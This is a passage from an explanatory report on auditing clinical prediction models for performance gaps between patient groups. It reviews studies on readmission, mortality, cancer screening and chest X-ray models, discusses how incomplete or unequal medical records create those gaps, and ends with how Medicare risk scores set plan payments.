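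The model's performance was equally mediocre across patient groups. Its overall AUROC was 0.689, it missed nearly four in ten readmissions in every group, and at most three in ten of the patients it flagged were readmitted. It did not use laboratory results, and its strongest input by far was the number of admissions in the previous year. A model this weak may show small gaps between groups partly because it has little accuracy to lose in any of them.

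The recorded outcome is also incomplete because MIMIC-IV covers only one hospital. A patient who goes home and is then admitted elsewhere counts as a success. If poorer patients use several hospitals more often, the audit would miss some of the model's errors for them. Adisa attributes the insurance gap to confounding rather than to the algorithm, but reports no test of that explanation.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 adults on the general medical wards of seven hospitals in Toronto. Every 24 hours, their model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on admissions from 2019 and 2020. The model performed consistently for men and women,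 but its performance varied with age, and its AUROC differed by as much as 0.12 between diagnostic groups.

The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the prevalence of the outcome in the group.

| Diagnostic group | AUROC | AUPRC |
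|---|---|---|
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Respiratory diseases | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Health status factors (mostly palliative care) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The palliative group has the worst AUROC and the best AUPRC of the five groups. Nearly all its members are gravely ill, so a model probably has trouble ranking them by risk, but when many patients in a group die, a high risk score is often right. An auditor who used only one of these metrics would judge these patients either the worst or the best served, depending on the metric.

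The choice of inputs also affected the gaps. Adding 18 long-term conditions to the model left its performance balanced between groups, while adding diagnosis codes improved performance overall but widened the gaps between diagnostic groups.

### Small gaps in AUROC, large gaps in AUPRC

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, found a similar discrepancy between AUROC and AUPRC when they compared racial groups. They audited models for three tasks. The first was predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. The data came from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston records. In a test set of 3,099 patients, the difference in AUROC looks minor, at 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients, but AUPRC was 0.62 for white patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

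These estimates are imprecise. Only 24 of the 270 Black patients in the test set died, so the 95% confidence interval for their AUPRC is wide, from 0.23 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for white patients, 253 of whom died. The model still did significantly better for white patients than for Black patients in a bootstrap test. Deaths were slightly rarer among Black patients (9% against 11%), which by itself lowers AUPRC, though probably not enough to explain the gap. Hispanic patients had the highest AUPRC (0.77), but only eight of them died, and the difference from white patients was not significant. The difference between men (0.65) and women (0.57) was not significant either.

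The model did worst for Black patients, even though they made up more of the training data (9%) than Hispanic patients (3%) or Asian patients (2%). This does not fit well with a common explanation for such gaps, that a model learns least about the groups with the fewest patients in its training data.

The second model uses data from a German transplant centre to predict whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days, making a new prediction each time data arrive. Its AUROC was 0.95 for men and 0.94 for women, but its AUPRC was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. AUPRC was also higher for kidneys from living donors (0.70) than for kidneys from deceased donors (0.53). Prevalence doesn't explain either gap. In the test data for which Roller and colleagues give counts, failure was slightly more common among women and among recipients of deceased donors' kidneys, which should have raised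 their AUPRC. Roller and colleagues suggest, without having tested either idea, that the sex gap may come from the larger number of men in the data or from using creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, without adjusting for sex.

The third model sorts patients arriving by ambulance at a German emergency department into four levels of urgency. It caught 86% of the most urgent cases overall, 78% among children, and 67% among patients with no recorded age. The last two figures are based on 18 and 6 such cases. When the model labelled a patient most urgent, it was right 27% of the time for men and 16% for women. The difference in prevalence could account for nearly all of this gap, because 1.8% of the men and 1.0% of the women were actually in that category, and the model caught almost the same share of those cases in both sexes.

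When the team checked the recorded triage urgency levels by hand, they found that about 30% were wrong, so some of the model's apparent errors must be correct answers. If nurses mislabel some kinds of patient more than others, part of the gap between groups comes from the labels. Roller and colleagues note a known tendency to overrate the urgency of children's cases, and the model's performance deviates most for children and the elderly.

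### Testing whether clinical differences explain a gap

A model might do worse for one group because its members' illnesses are harder to judge. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tried to test this in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*. They audited three models on 5,911 CT scans of 3,492 heavy smokers from a US trial that ran from 2002 to 2007, and 581 of the scans showed cancer. Sybil examines the whole scan, while Venkadesh21 examines only the area around nodules (small lumps) that a human reader has already marked. PanCan2b is a simpler formula that combines features of the nodule with facts about the patient, including sex.

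Sybil had an AUROC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. With the threshold set so that 90% of all cancer-free scans went unflagged, it detected 66% of cancers in women and 53% in men. The trial had more men than women, so this is another case where a model did worse for the larger group, when the opposite would be expected. Venkadesh21 had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes.

Venkadesh21's gap was by race. With its own threshold set in the same way, it caught 69% of cancers in white participants and 39% in Black participants. Only 28 cancerous scans came from Black participants, and the model caught 11 of them, so the confidence interval for the 39% runs from 23% to 59%. The gap was smaller at two other thresholds. It was 14 points at the 6% risk that one screening protocol uses to call people back early, and 8 points at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of all cancers. At both thresholds, the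 confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped.

To look for explanations, the team took the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the two groups. They split the scans by one factor at a time and ruled out the factor as an explanation if the gap persisted in either part. For example, 34% of the men and 13% of the women had worked without a mask in jobs dangerous to the lungs. Sybil's AUROC was 0.79 for both sexes among people with this history, but 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men among everyone else, so the team ruled out this factor.

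Only height came close to explaining Sybil's sex gap. Within each height band, the difference in AUROC was about 0.04 and no longer significant, but few women in the trial were taller than 68 inches, so the comparison among tall people was weak. Gaur and colleagues did not accept height as a clinical explanation because height has no strong link to lung cancer. They suggest that Sybil may be using traits such as sex, height and weight as a shortcut, since earlier work had shown that it can detect them from a scan.

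Other gaps did have a plausible clinical explanation. Sybil's AUROC was 0.81 for people with a body mass index below 25 and 0.86 for people with a higher one. The lower-BMI group more often had emphysema, a lung disease that makes Sybil less accurate, and among people with emphysema the gap shrank to 0.03. All three models produced more false alarms for people who had not finished high school. Age and nodule size accounted for this difference in PanCan2b, but no single factor accounted for it in the other two models.

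The method tends to leave gaps unexplained, because a gap that vanishes in one part of the data but remains in the other counts as persisting. One example is high blood pressure, which was more common among Black participants (54% against 33%). Among people without it, Venkadesh21 had an AUROC of 0.93 for Black participants and 0.90 for white participants. Among people with it, the model detected 19% of cancers in Black participants and 65% in white participants. The team concluded that blood pressure did not explain the racial gap. But the 19% is three scans out of 16, and the result for people without high blood pressure comes from at most 12 cancers, so neither part of the data has enough cases to settle the question.

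Splitting the data by one factor at a time also misses combinations of factors, and there were too few cancers among Black participants to split by several at once. Gaur and colleagues classify the gaps that remain as unfair under JustEFAB, an ethical framework that counts a gap as unfair if clinical need does not explain it. A more cautious reading is that no single recorded factor explains the remaining gaps.

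### Groups found by algorithm

All of these audits compare groups defined in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to look for groups. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. The algorithm clustered X-rays that had similar representations in a separate, general-purpose image model and similar predicted probabilities from the heart model. It found 15 groups in one tenth of the data, and the team measured performance on another tenth (22,281 images).

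Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across the discovered groups, though the upper figure is 0.92 in the study's detailed results. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that conventional audits miss important failures.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the model classified almost every heart as enlarged. About 61% of the group's images did show an enlarged heart, so flagging every image would have given the same accuracy. The algorithm, unlike a division by sex or race, clusters images partly by the model's output, so it is likely to put many confident positive predictions in one group. Such a group is almost guaranteed to have high sensitivity and very low specificity. The clustering probably also explains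 part of the group's low AUROC of 0.67, since images with similar scores are hard to rank.

In another discovered group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts. Its accuracy there was still 0.89 because few of the images showed the condition. In a different group, where accuracy was 0.76, the researchers found pacemakers in many of the images. After they retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is uncertain because only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, but the retraining didn't require any such labels.

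The team also tested the algorithm on X-rays altered to create known groups. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, both or neither to each image, and made the marks more common on images with enlarged hearts. The algorithm separated all four combinations without any information about the marks.

For real X-rays, nobody knows which groups are the correct ones to find. Several of the 15 groups matched recorded attributes only partly or not at all. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose image model with one trained on biomedical images, they found gaps of similar size but different groups, some linked to lung disease. A discovered group is therefore best treated as a lead for a specialist to follow up. In the meantime, the hospital can still act on it, for example by sending X-rays like those of the heavier men to a radiologist.

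### Why audits disagree

Audits of the same model can produce different results. Earlier analyses found no difference in Sybil's AUROC between men and women, either in another part of the same screening trial or in scans from two US hospitals. An earlier comparison by race included only five cancerous scans from Black participants. A gap measured in one population may be absent in another, and with so few cases, results that differ may still be compatible.

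Performance can also change within a single hospital. When one of the Toronto hospitals began ordering fewer BNP tests, which are blood tests for heart failure, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. Both drops are at least as large as the spread across the five diagnostic groups in the main audit. Subasri and colleagues also trained a model at community hospitals and tested it on patients at academic hospitals. AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26.

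Performance gaps also depend on the outcome being predicted. Adisa's readmission model showed only small differences by insurance, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies in which models predicting intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks all performed worse in populations with lower socioeconomic status.

Which patient group a model serves worse can depend on which errors are counted. The chest X-ray model was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients (0.83 against 0.87), but it detected a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients (60% against 43%).

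Auditors have no agreed standard for resolving these differences. According to the 2024 readmission study, there is no accepted quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed models give biased results. Researchers therefore set their own limits. Adisa accepted AUROC gaps of up to 0.05. By that rule, the mortality model in *One Size Fits None* would pass a comparison of Black and white patients, despite the 0.17 gap in AUPRC.

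An audit can show that a model performed differently for two groups in one set of records, but identifying the cause takes other evidence. The diabetes model, for example, caught fewer cases among people who had delayed care, which could be because their cases were harder or their records were thinner. The drop after the change in BNP testing is better evidence about the cause than most, because the hospital stayed the same. But the share of patients who died sometimes changed during such shifts, so the patients may have changed too.

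Harm is harder still to establish, because it depends on what staff do with a prediction. The recent audits all scored past patients, so the scores did not affect their care. The 2019 study came closer, since health systems were using the algorithm to choose people for extra help. But its estimate of 46.5% concerns selection for the programme, and how much patients lost by being left out depends on how well the programme worked.

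## How differences between patients and differences in their records combine

To trace a performance gap to its sources, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split it into three parts that call for different remedies. They work with expected error, which is the average error of all the models that one algorithm would produce if it trained on many random samples of patients. For a group a:

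expected error_a = noise_a + bias_a + variance_a

The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

### Noise, bias and variance

Noise is the error that even the best prediction from the available data would make. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them will die. The best yes-or-no prediction is that all of them will survive, which is wrong for 20 patients, so the noise is 0.20. Suppose a new blood test then picks out 25 of these patients, of whom 17 will die, leaving 3 deaths among the other 75. The best prediction becomes death for the 25 and survival for the 75. It is wrong for 8 patients in the first group and 3 in the second, so the noise falls to 0.11.

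Bias here is the extra error that arises because the algorithm's typical prediction across many training sets differs from the best possible one. The term is statistical and does not imply prejudice. For example, a model in which risk rises steadily with blood pressure will mispredict risk for patients whose pressure is dangerously low, however many patients it is trained on.

Variance is the extra error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training sample. It tends to be large when a flexible model learns about a group from few patients.

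In the following invented example, a model errs more for group D than for group C.

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Group D | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Under squared error, the three parts add up. For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues weight them. For example, variance reduces error wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a model trained on an unusual sample may then give the better answer.

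### What each remedy can change

More patients from group D would reduce its variance. Chen and colleagues describe a group's error as a curve, αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training patients and δ is a floor of noise and bias that extra patients can't lower. Group D's floor is 0.16. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of group D patients halves the part of its error above the floor, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the gap narrows from 0.08 to 0.055. Unlimited patients from both groups would still leave a gap of 0.04.

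A model or representation that fits group D better could remove that group's extra 0.02 of bias. Separating the kinds of code in a record might do this for Ruth, the patient with cancer, diabetes and kidney disease, if the existing model fails to keep her codes distinct. But a more flexible model usually has higher variance, so the same change could harm a small group.

The remaining 0.02 is noise, which only new or more accurate measurements can reduce. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero without new information or added bias or variance. In the example, the hospital could close the last 0.02 by learning more about the patients in group D. The alternative, called levelling down, is to add 0.02 of error to group C's predictions.

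The differences can also cancel. If group D had 0.02 less noise than group C and 0.02 more bias, with equal variance, an audit would show no gap. A better-fitting model would then reduce group D's error but open a gap between the groups.

A representation can add error by discarding information. Any rule that predicts from the representation is also a rule that predicts from the full record, so the best rule based on the representation can at most equal the best rule based on the record. If a representation drops the blood test from the earlier example, the best achievable error rises from 0.11 back to 0.20, and no later training on that representation can lower it. Discarding detail may still reduce total error if it lowers variance by more than it raises the best achievable error. But if the test was informative only in the better-served group, dropping it would narrow the gap by making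 predictions worse for that group, without improving them for the other.

The decomposition is limited in what it can reveal about records. It treats the recorded outcome as true, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside errors in the outcome. It also counts errors due to unpredictable disease and errors due to uninformative records together as noise. For example, Daniel puts off appointments he can't afford, so his record lacks the blood test that would reveal his diabetes. A model's error about him counts as noise, just like its error about a patient whose illness nobody could have foreseen.

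### The decomposition applied to data

Chen and colleagues first examined a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the false negative rate shrank by 40%. By extrapolating to unlimited data, they estimated that a gap of about 0.04 would remain in the false negative rate and 0.08 in the false positive rate. The estimated false positive gap is no smaller than the one they had already observed, so training on more people of the same kind would not have narrowed it.

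"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" tests a model that predicts death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care, using data on 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. It was highest for patients whose ethnicity was listed as "other". Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates, so death rates don't explain that gap. Some of the differences between groups shrank with more training data.

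Chen and colleagues then sorted the notes by topic to find where the gaps were largest. Across ethnic groups, the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. They suggest collecting more variables on such patients, or data from more of them. Some of the spread may be due to chance, because the smallest ethnic group had only about 570 patients in all, few of whom would have had cancer.

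Training a separate model for each group, a possible way to reduce bias, raised the error for both groups in preliminary tests because each model was trained on fewer patients.

Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining the model on resampled patients. Noise is harder to estimate because, with many variables, no method is sure to converge on the right value without further assumptions about the data. Researchers can often establish that more patients would narrow a gap, but they can rarely say how much of the remaining gap any model could remove.

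### When the same diagnosis carries different risks

Real differences between patients can force a choice between bias and variance. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026), in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, compared deaths by ethnicity in eICU, a database of US intensive care patients. Overall mortality was nearly the same for Asian patients (9.4%) and white patients (9.8%), but among those admitted with cardiac arrest it was 41% for Asian patients and 21% for white patients. If similar patients in the two groups really face different risks, a model that ignores ethnicity is biased, but one that tries to learn the difference has little data to learn from. The 41% is based on 11 deaths among 27 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 59%.

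Xu and colleagues used 67 predictors and three methods to estimate how the odds of death after cardiac arrest differed between Asian and white patients. A standard method that penalizes large effects estimated the difference as exactly zero. Without the penalty, the calculation failed to converge because only 49 Asian patients had died. Their own method, which corrects for errors carried over from the model of white patients, estimated that the odds were 2.7 times as high for Asian patients after adjustment (confidence interval 1.05 to 7.0). They found differences in the same direction for Hispanic patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and for Native American patients with overdoses.

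They also proved that when one group is very small, the precision of such an estimate depends on the number of patients in that group, however many others the database contains.

The adjustment covers only what the database records, so a difference in risk that remains after adjustment can still come from gaps in the record. For example, if Asian patients reached hospital later after cardiac arrest and nobody entered the delay, its effect would appear in the results as a difference between ethnic groups.

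### Access to care

Zink and colleagues studied how poor access to care affects patients' records and, in turn, the predictions based on them. They used data from All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to hospital records. The standard-care group was the 46% of participants who reported no trouble affording care and no delays in the previous year. Among all participants, 43% had trouble affording care and 35% had delayed it because of cost, nervousness, work or other obstacles, with many reporting both.

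The team treated participants' own reports of 37 conditions as the truth and counted how often the hospital record lacked a condition that a participant had reported. For 29 of the 37 conditions, the record was significantly less reliable for people with poor access. Depression, for example, was missing from the records of 64% of people with poor access who reported it, compared with 60% in the standard-care group. People with poor access had an average of 2.0 conditions missing from their records, compared with 1.7 for the others, but they also reported more illness, so more conditions could be missing. After adjustment for the condition, poor access had a small effect, lowering the chance that a reported condition was on record by about 1 percentage point, or 2 points when the search covered only the previous year.

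A penalized logistic regression predicted which of 52,046 participants with no diabetes on record would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its inputs were two years of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, counts of procedures and drugs, and demographic details. Its AUROC was 0.754 and did not differ significantly between the access groups. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points lower for people who had delayed care than for the standard-care group (57.0% against 66.4%). For people who had trouble affording care, it was 58.2%. The gap in balanced accuracy was only 3.6 points because the model produced slightly fewer false positives among people with poor access.

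Lower sensitivity and higher specificity suggest that people with poor access to care received lower scores overall, so fewer of them crossed the shared threshold. Sparse records could cause this, but so could age, since diabetes models usually give younger people lower scores. In this sample, participants who had delayed care were 45 on average, compared with 58 in the standard-care group.

Zink and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the model an indicator of whether a person had standard care slightly raised sensitivity for those who had delayed care. Adding the conditions that participants had reported in the survey raised sensitivity much more. Among people who had trouble affording care, it rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps with the standard-care group shrank greatly or disappeared. In terms of the decomposition, the survey reduced noise by supplying information that the hospital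 record lacked.

The survey also asked whether people had diabetes. The study excluded people whose records showed diabetes but not those who reported it only in the survey, and the team added all the self-reported conditions to the model. Some of the gain may therefore come from people who already knew they had diabetes but whose hospital recorded it later. That would still be a benefit of better records, but a smaller one than predicting new disease.

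The 9.4-point gap is also less certain than the published figures suggest. About 0.7% of the people who had delayed care developed recorded diabetes, or roughly 130 cases. The study reports a confidence interval of 56.3% to 57.7% for sensitivity in this group, but with so few cases a standard interval would run from about 48% to 65%. Calculated the same way, the margin of error for the gap is about 11 or 12 points.

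A condition missing from one hospital's record may also have been recorded at another hospital. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* notes that most US record systems do not capture care from outside their own network, and that access to care affects how people move between systems. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* mentions internal checks that found significant potential for missing data in the programme's hospital records. Some of the unreliability that Zink and colleagues measured may therefore reflect care spread across several systems rather than care that patients did not receive.

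### Missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason for the gap, and *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual three categories to medical records. Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory loses a sample. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information, such as age. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when a doctor skips a test because the patient looks well.

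Zhu and colleagues checked whether missing data in MIMIC-IV carry information about outcomes. For each patient, they noted which of six kinds of data were present: demographic details, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory values and clinical notes. They found 47 combinations in the data for predicting death and 54 in the data for readmission. They then measured how much uncertainty about the outcome remained once the combination was known. About 29% of the survivors had a combination that left little uncertainty, below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen by chance when few patients share a combination, since most patients survive.

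A model can use such patterns, because a missing test often means a doctor judged it unnecessary. But a missing test can mean different things in different groups. If people with good access lack a blood sugar result mainly because a doctor saw no reason to order one, a model will learn to associate a missing result with lower risk. Daniel has no result because he stayed at home. The model will lower his predicted risk too, and its error will be larger in groups with more patients like him.

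### Undertesting

Missing tests do more damage when the test results define the outcome. Researchers often identify sepsis or infection from laboratory results and count untested patients as free of the disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) analyses what happens when doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain record have an infection, in each of two groups of equal size. Doctors test everyone in the first group and a random half of the second. Infections in untested patients go unrecorded, so the data show infection in 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the model can't distinguish the groups, it learns a risk of 30% for everyone and underestimates both groups' risk equally. If it can distinguish them, for example by neighbourhood, it learns the correct risk for the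 first group but half the true risk for the second.

An audit based on recorded infections would rank the two models in the wrong order. The second model would appear perfectly calibrated in both groups, while the first would appear to underestimate risk in the well-tested group and overestimate it in the other.

Chang and colleagues proved that undertesting alone creates no gap in ranking if the groups have the same characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics. They compared AUROC within each group and a cross-group version, the chance that a random patient with the disease in one group ranks above a random patient without it in the other. A gap can appear when unequal testing coincides with a difference between the patients. The groups may have different characteristics, such as different rates of high blood pressure, or the same characteristics may imply different risks,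 as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men.

The team worked out when groups that differ only in their characteristics would still show no gap. The theorem assumes that tests are accurate, that doctors test everyone above some level of risk and a small random share of the rest, that patients have the disease exactly when a risk score exceeds a cut-off, and that the spread of this score is equal in both groups. Under these conditions, no gap arises if doctors undertest the lower-risk group, so the concern is undertesting of the higher-risk group. The team's simulations supported the theory, but neither the proofs nor the simulations can show how large such gaps are in hospitals.

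In the invented infection example, hiding group membership from the model would help because the patients were alike and only the testing differed. It would raise the second group's estimated risk from 20% to 30%, closer to the true 40%, but make the first group's estimate worse. If the true risks had been 40% and 20%, with equal testing, hiding group membership would have made both estimates wrong. Making groups look alike can therefore correct estimates when only the records differ, but it introduces errors when the patients themselves differ.

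Observed differences in testing are smaller than in the example. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) covers 336,824 emergency visits at the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC and 541,310 at a hospital in Michigan. The study paired visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same triage urgency score.

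| Test, Boston hospital, matched visits | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The results in Michigan were similar. In Boston, matching reduced the difference for the complete blood count from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Most of the raw difference was therefore associated with age, sex, complaint and urgency rather than with race itself. The urgency score may itself be biased, but matching without it gave similar results. Matching also excluded most of the data, keeping only 19% of white patients' visits in Boston.

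The study measured testing but did not train a model, and it could not determine whether white patients were tested the right amount or too much. The difference for blood cultures, which doctors use to confirm serious infections, is under one percentage point, but it means Black patients had about 8% fewer. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those performed, about 8% of detectable infections would be absent from Black patients' records. The true share is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to skip the test when they don't suspect an infection. An effect of this size could contribute to a performance gap, but it would not alone explain gaps as wide as those in some audits.

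### Measurement error

Even when doctors order a test, it can be less accurate in one group than in another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens point out that their argument also covers this case, because a false negative result has the same effect on the recorded outcome as not testing.

Errors in a model's inputs work differently. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Suppose the device reads 3 percentage points too high on average for these patients, so a true value of 88% appears as 91%. A model that receives only the reading will underestimate their risk. In principle, the model could correct this constant error if it also had each patient's skin colour and enough arterial blood tests to learn the size of the error. Recorded race is a poor substitute for skin colour, which varies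 widely within every racial category.

If the readings also scatter more widely around the true value in patients with darker skin, the model cannot correct this random error. Reducing it requires a better device or a blood test. The problem gets worse if the hospital also uses the oximeter to define the outcome, such as respiratory failure. Patients whose low oxygen the device misses are then recorded as healthy, and an audit based on those outcomes would count the model as correct when it predicts that they are healthy.

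### Late care, fast progression and infrequent visits

Some statistical models try to describe the patient and the recording process together. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, built one for chronic diseases. It treats the severity of a disease as a hidden quantity that starts at Z_0 on the first visit and rises at a rate R:

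Z_t = Z_0 + R × t

At each visit, doctors record measurements that depend on severity, plus random error:

X_t = F × Z_t + b + error

The rate of visits, λ_t, depends on severity and on the patient's group a:

log λ_t = β_0 + β_Z × Z_t + β_a

Groups can differ in three ways. Patients in one group may be sicker when they start care (a higher average Z_0), get worse faster (a higher average R), or see doctors less often at the same severity (a lower β_a). The link between severity and measurements, given by F and b, is the same for everyone.

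Chiang and colleagues proved that a model that leaves out any one of these differences underestimates severity in the disadvantaged group and overestimates it in the other. Because each measurement is imprecise, a sensible estimate of severity lies between the measured value and the average for similar patients. Suppose a patient's measured severity is 1, the average across all patients is 0, and the two are weighted equally. The estimate is then 0.5. If patients in this person's group first receive care late, and typically arrive with a severity of 1, the estimate should be 1, so using the average across all patients makes it too low.

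The same reasoning applies to faster progression. A given measurement three years after the first visit points to a sicker patient in a group that worsens quickly. Visit frequency also affects what a visit or a gap in the record implies. In a group that rarely sees doctors, people who do come in have probably waited until their symptoms were worse, and a long gap between visits is weaker evidence of health. A model that took this into account would lower Daniel's predicted risk less because of his empty record.

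The team simulated data in which they knew every patient's true severity, then fitted the full model and three reduced versions. Errors are in standard deviations of the reference group's initial severity.

| Model | Average error, disadvantaged group | Average error, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Ignores late first care | −0.89 | +1.02 |
| Ignores faster progression | −0.04 | +0.20 |
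| Ignores less frequent visits | −0.37 | +0.33 |

In these simulations, ignoring late first care worsened results by far the most, while ignoring faster progression barely changed results for the disadvantaged group. The sizes of these effects depend on the values the team chose to simulate. The simulated data also followed the full model's assumptions, which gave that model an advantage.

They then fitted the model to records of 2,942 heart failure patients in a New York hospital system from 2012 to 2020. The measurements were blood pressure, heart rate, BNP (a blood marker of heart failure) and ejection fraction (the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out). Black and Asian patients were significantly sicker than white patients at their first recorded visit, by the equivalent of 3.0 and 3.8 years of disease progression at the average rate. Black patients also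 made 10% fewer visits than white patients at the same estimated severity.

A version of the model without these group differences placed fewer visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter than the full model did. This matches the theory, but nobody knows these patients' true severity, so the comparison can't confirm that the full model's estimates are better. The full model was slightly worse at predicting future measurements than repeating each patient's last value. It was designed to separate the sources of disparity, which depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

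### Separating the patient from the record

Chiang and colleagues' model assumes that a measurement reflects severity in the same way in every group. Suppose BNP averages 10 units higher in one group, and each extra point of severity raises it by 5. The group may be two points sicker, or it may be equally sick and have BNP readings 10 units higher for reasons unrelated to heart failure. The data would be identical in either case. They acknowledge that the model could no longer identify the disparities if they let the link between severity and measurements vary by group. An oximeter that reads differently in darker skin would violate the assumption, and data from more patients would not solve the problem.

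Information from outside the record can help separate the effects of patient differences from those of record differences. The access-to-care study added survey answers while keeping the same patients and outcome, so a rise in sensitivity can't come from a change in who the patients were. This is the best evidence here that incomplete records cause part of a performance gap. The study can't show how large that part is, because the survey answers could also compensate for real differences in illness that even a complete hospital record would have missed. The outcome also still came from hospital records, which leave out undiagnosed diabetes.

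Matching emergency visits means holding some features of the patients constant and comparing what doctors recorded. It can show that testing differs among patients who are similar in age, sex, complaint and urgency score. But the records would look the same whether a nurse or doctor saw something these features don't capture or treated two equally ill patients differently.

Separating the effects of patient differences from those of record differences more cleanly would require giving everyone the same accurate test, whether or not a doctor had ordered it. The comparison of recorded diabetes among people whose blood tests were all in the diabetic range comes close for a single disease. Researchers could then train one model on the usual records and another on those records plus the test results, and score both against the true outcomes. The improvement in each group would show how much the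 usual records had limited the model's performance for that group. Any remaining gap between groups could still reflect bias, variance or information that the test did not supply, so it would not measure the effect of patient differences alone.

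## An experiment that separated the codes in insurance claims

In a 2025 study in Information Systems Research, Morid and Liu Sheng used insurance claims to test whether a model could predict better for patients like Ruth, without any new measurements, by processing different kinds of codes separately. They built a neural network with separate channels for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and payments, and compared it with networks that take in everything together. Predictions improved for both disabled and relatively healthy patients, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. It is less certain how much of this came from separating the codes, or whether the method would help the groups that audits usually compare.

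### How predicted costs set payments

Capitation is the fixed amount that Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan for each member. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the average at $16,242 per member for 2026. Each member's payment is a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate depends on the plan's bid and a ceiling for the county. The risk score is the member's expected cost relative to that of the average person in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service. If the base rate is $12,000 and Ruth's score is 3, her plan receives $36,000 for the year.

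Adjusting payments this way is called risk adjustment. Without it, a plan would receive the same $12,000 for Ruth as for a healthy 72-year-old and would have a financial reason to avoid her. Medicare calculates the scores from age, sex, disability, eligibility for Medicaid, a few other facts, and the diagnoses that plans submitted for the previous year. It groups the diagnoses into categories with similar treatment costs. Some categories form a hierarchy, so if a patient has codes for several stages of chronic kidney disease, Medicare scores only the most severe. The formula does not include the procedures a patient had or their cost.

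MedPAC describes the purpose as predicting costs accurately on average for large groups, rather than for each person. Suppose a formula predicts $10,000 for each of ten people, five of whom cost $5,000 and five $15,000. A plan that enrols all ten breaks even, although the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 67%. A plan that attracts only the five cheaper people makes $25,000.

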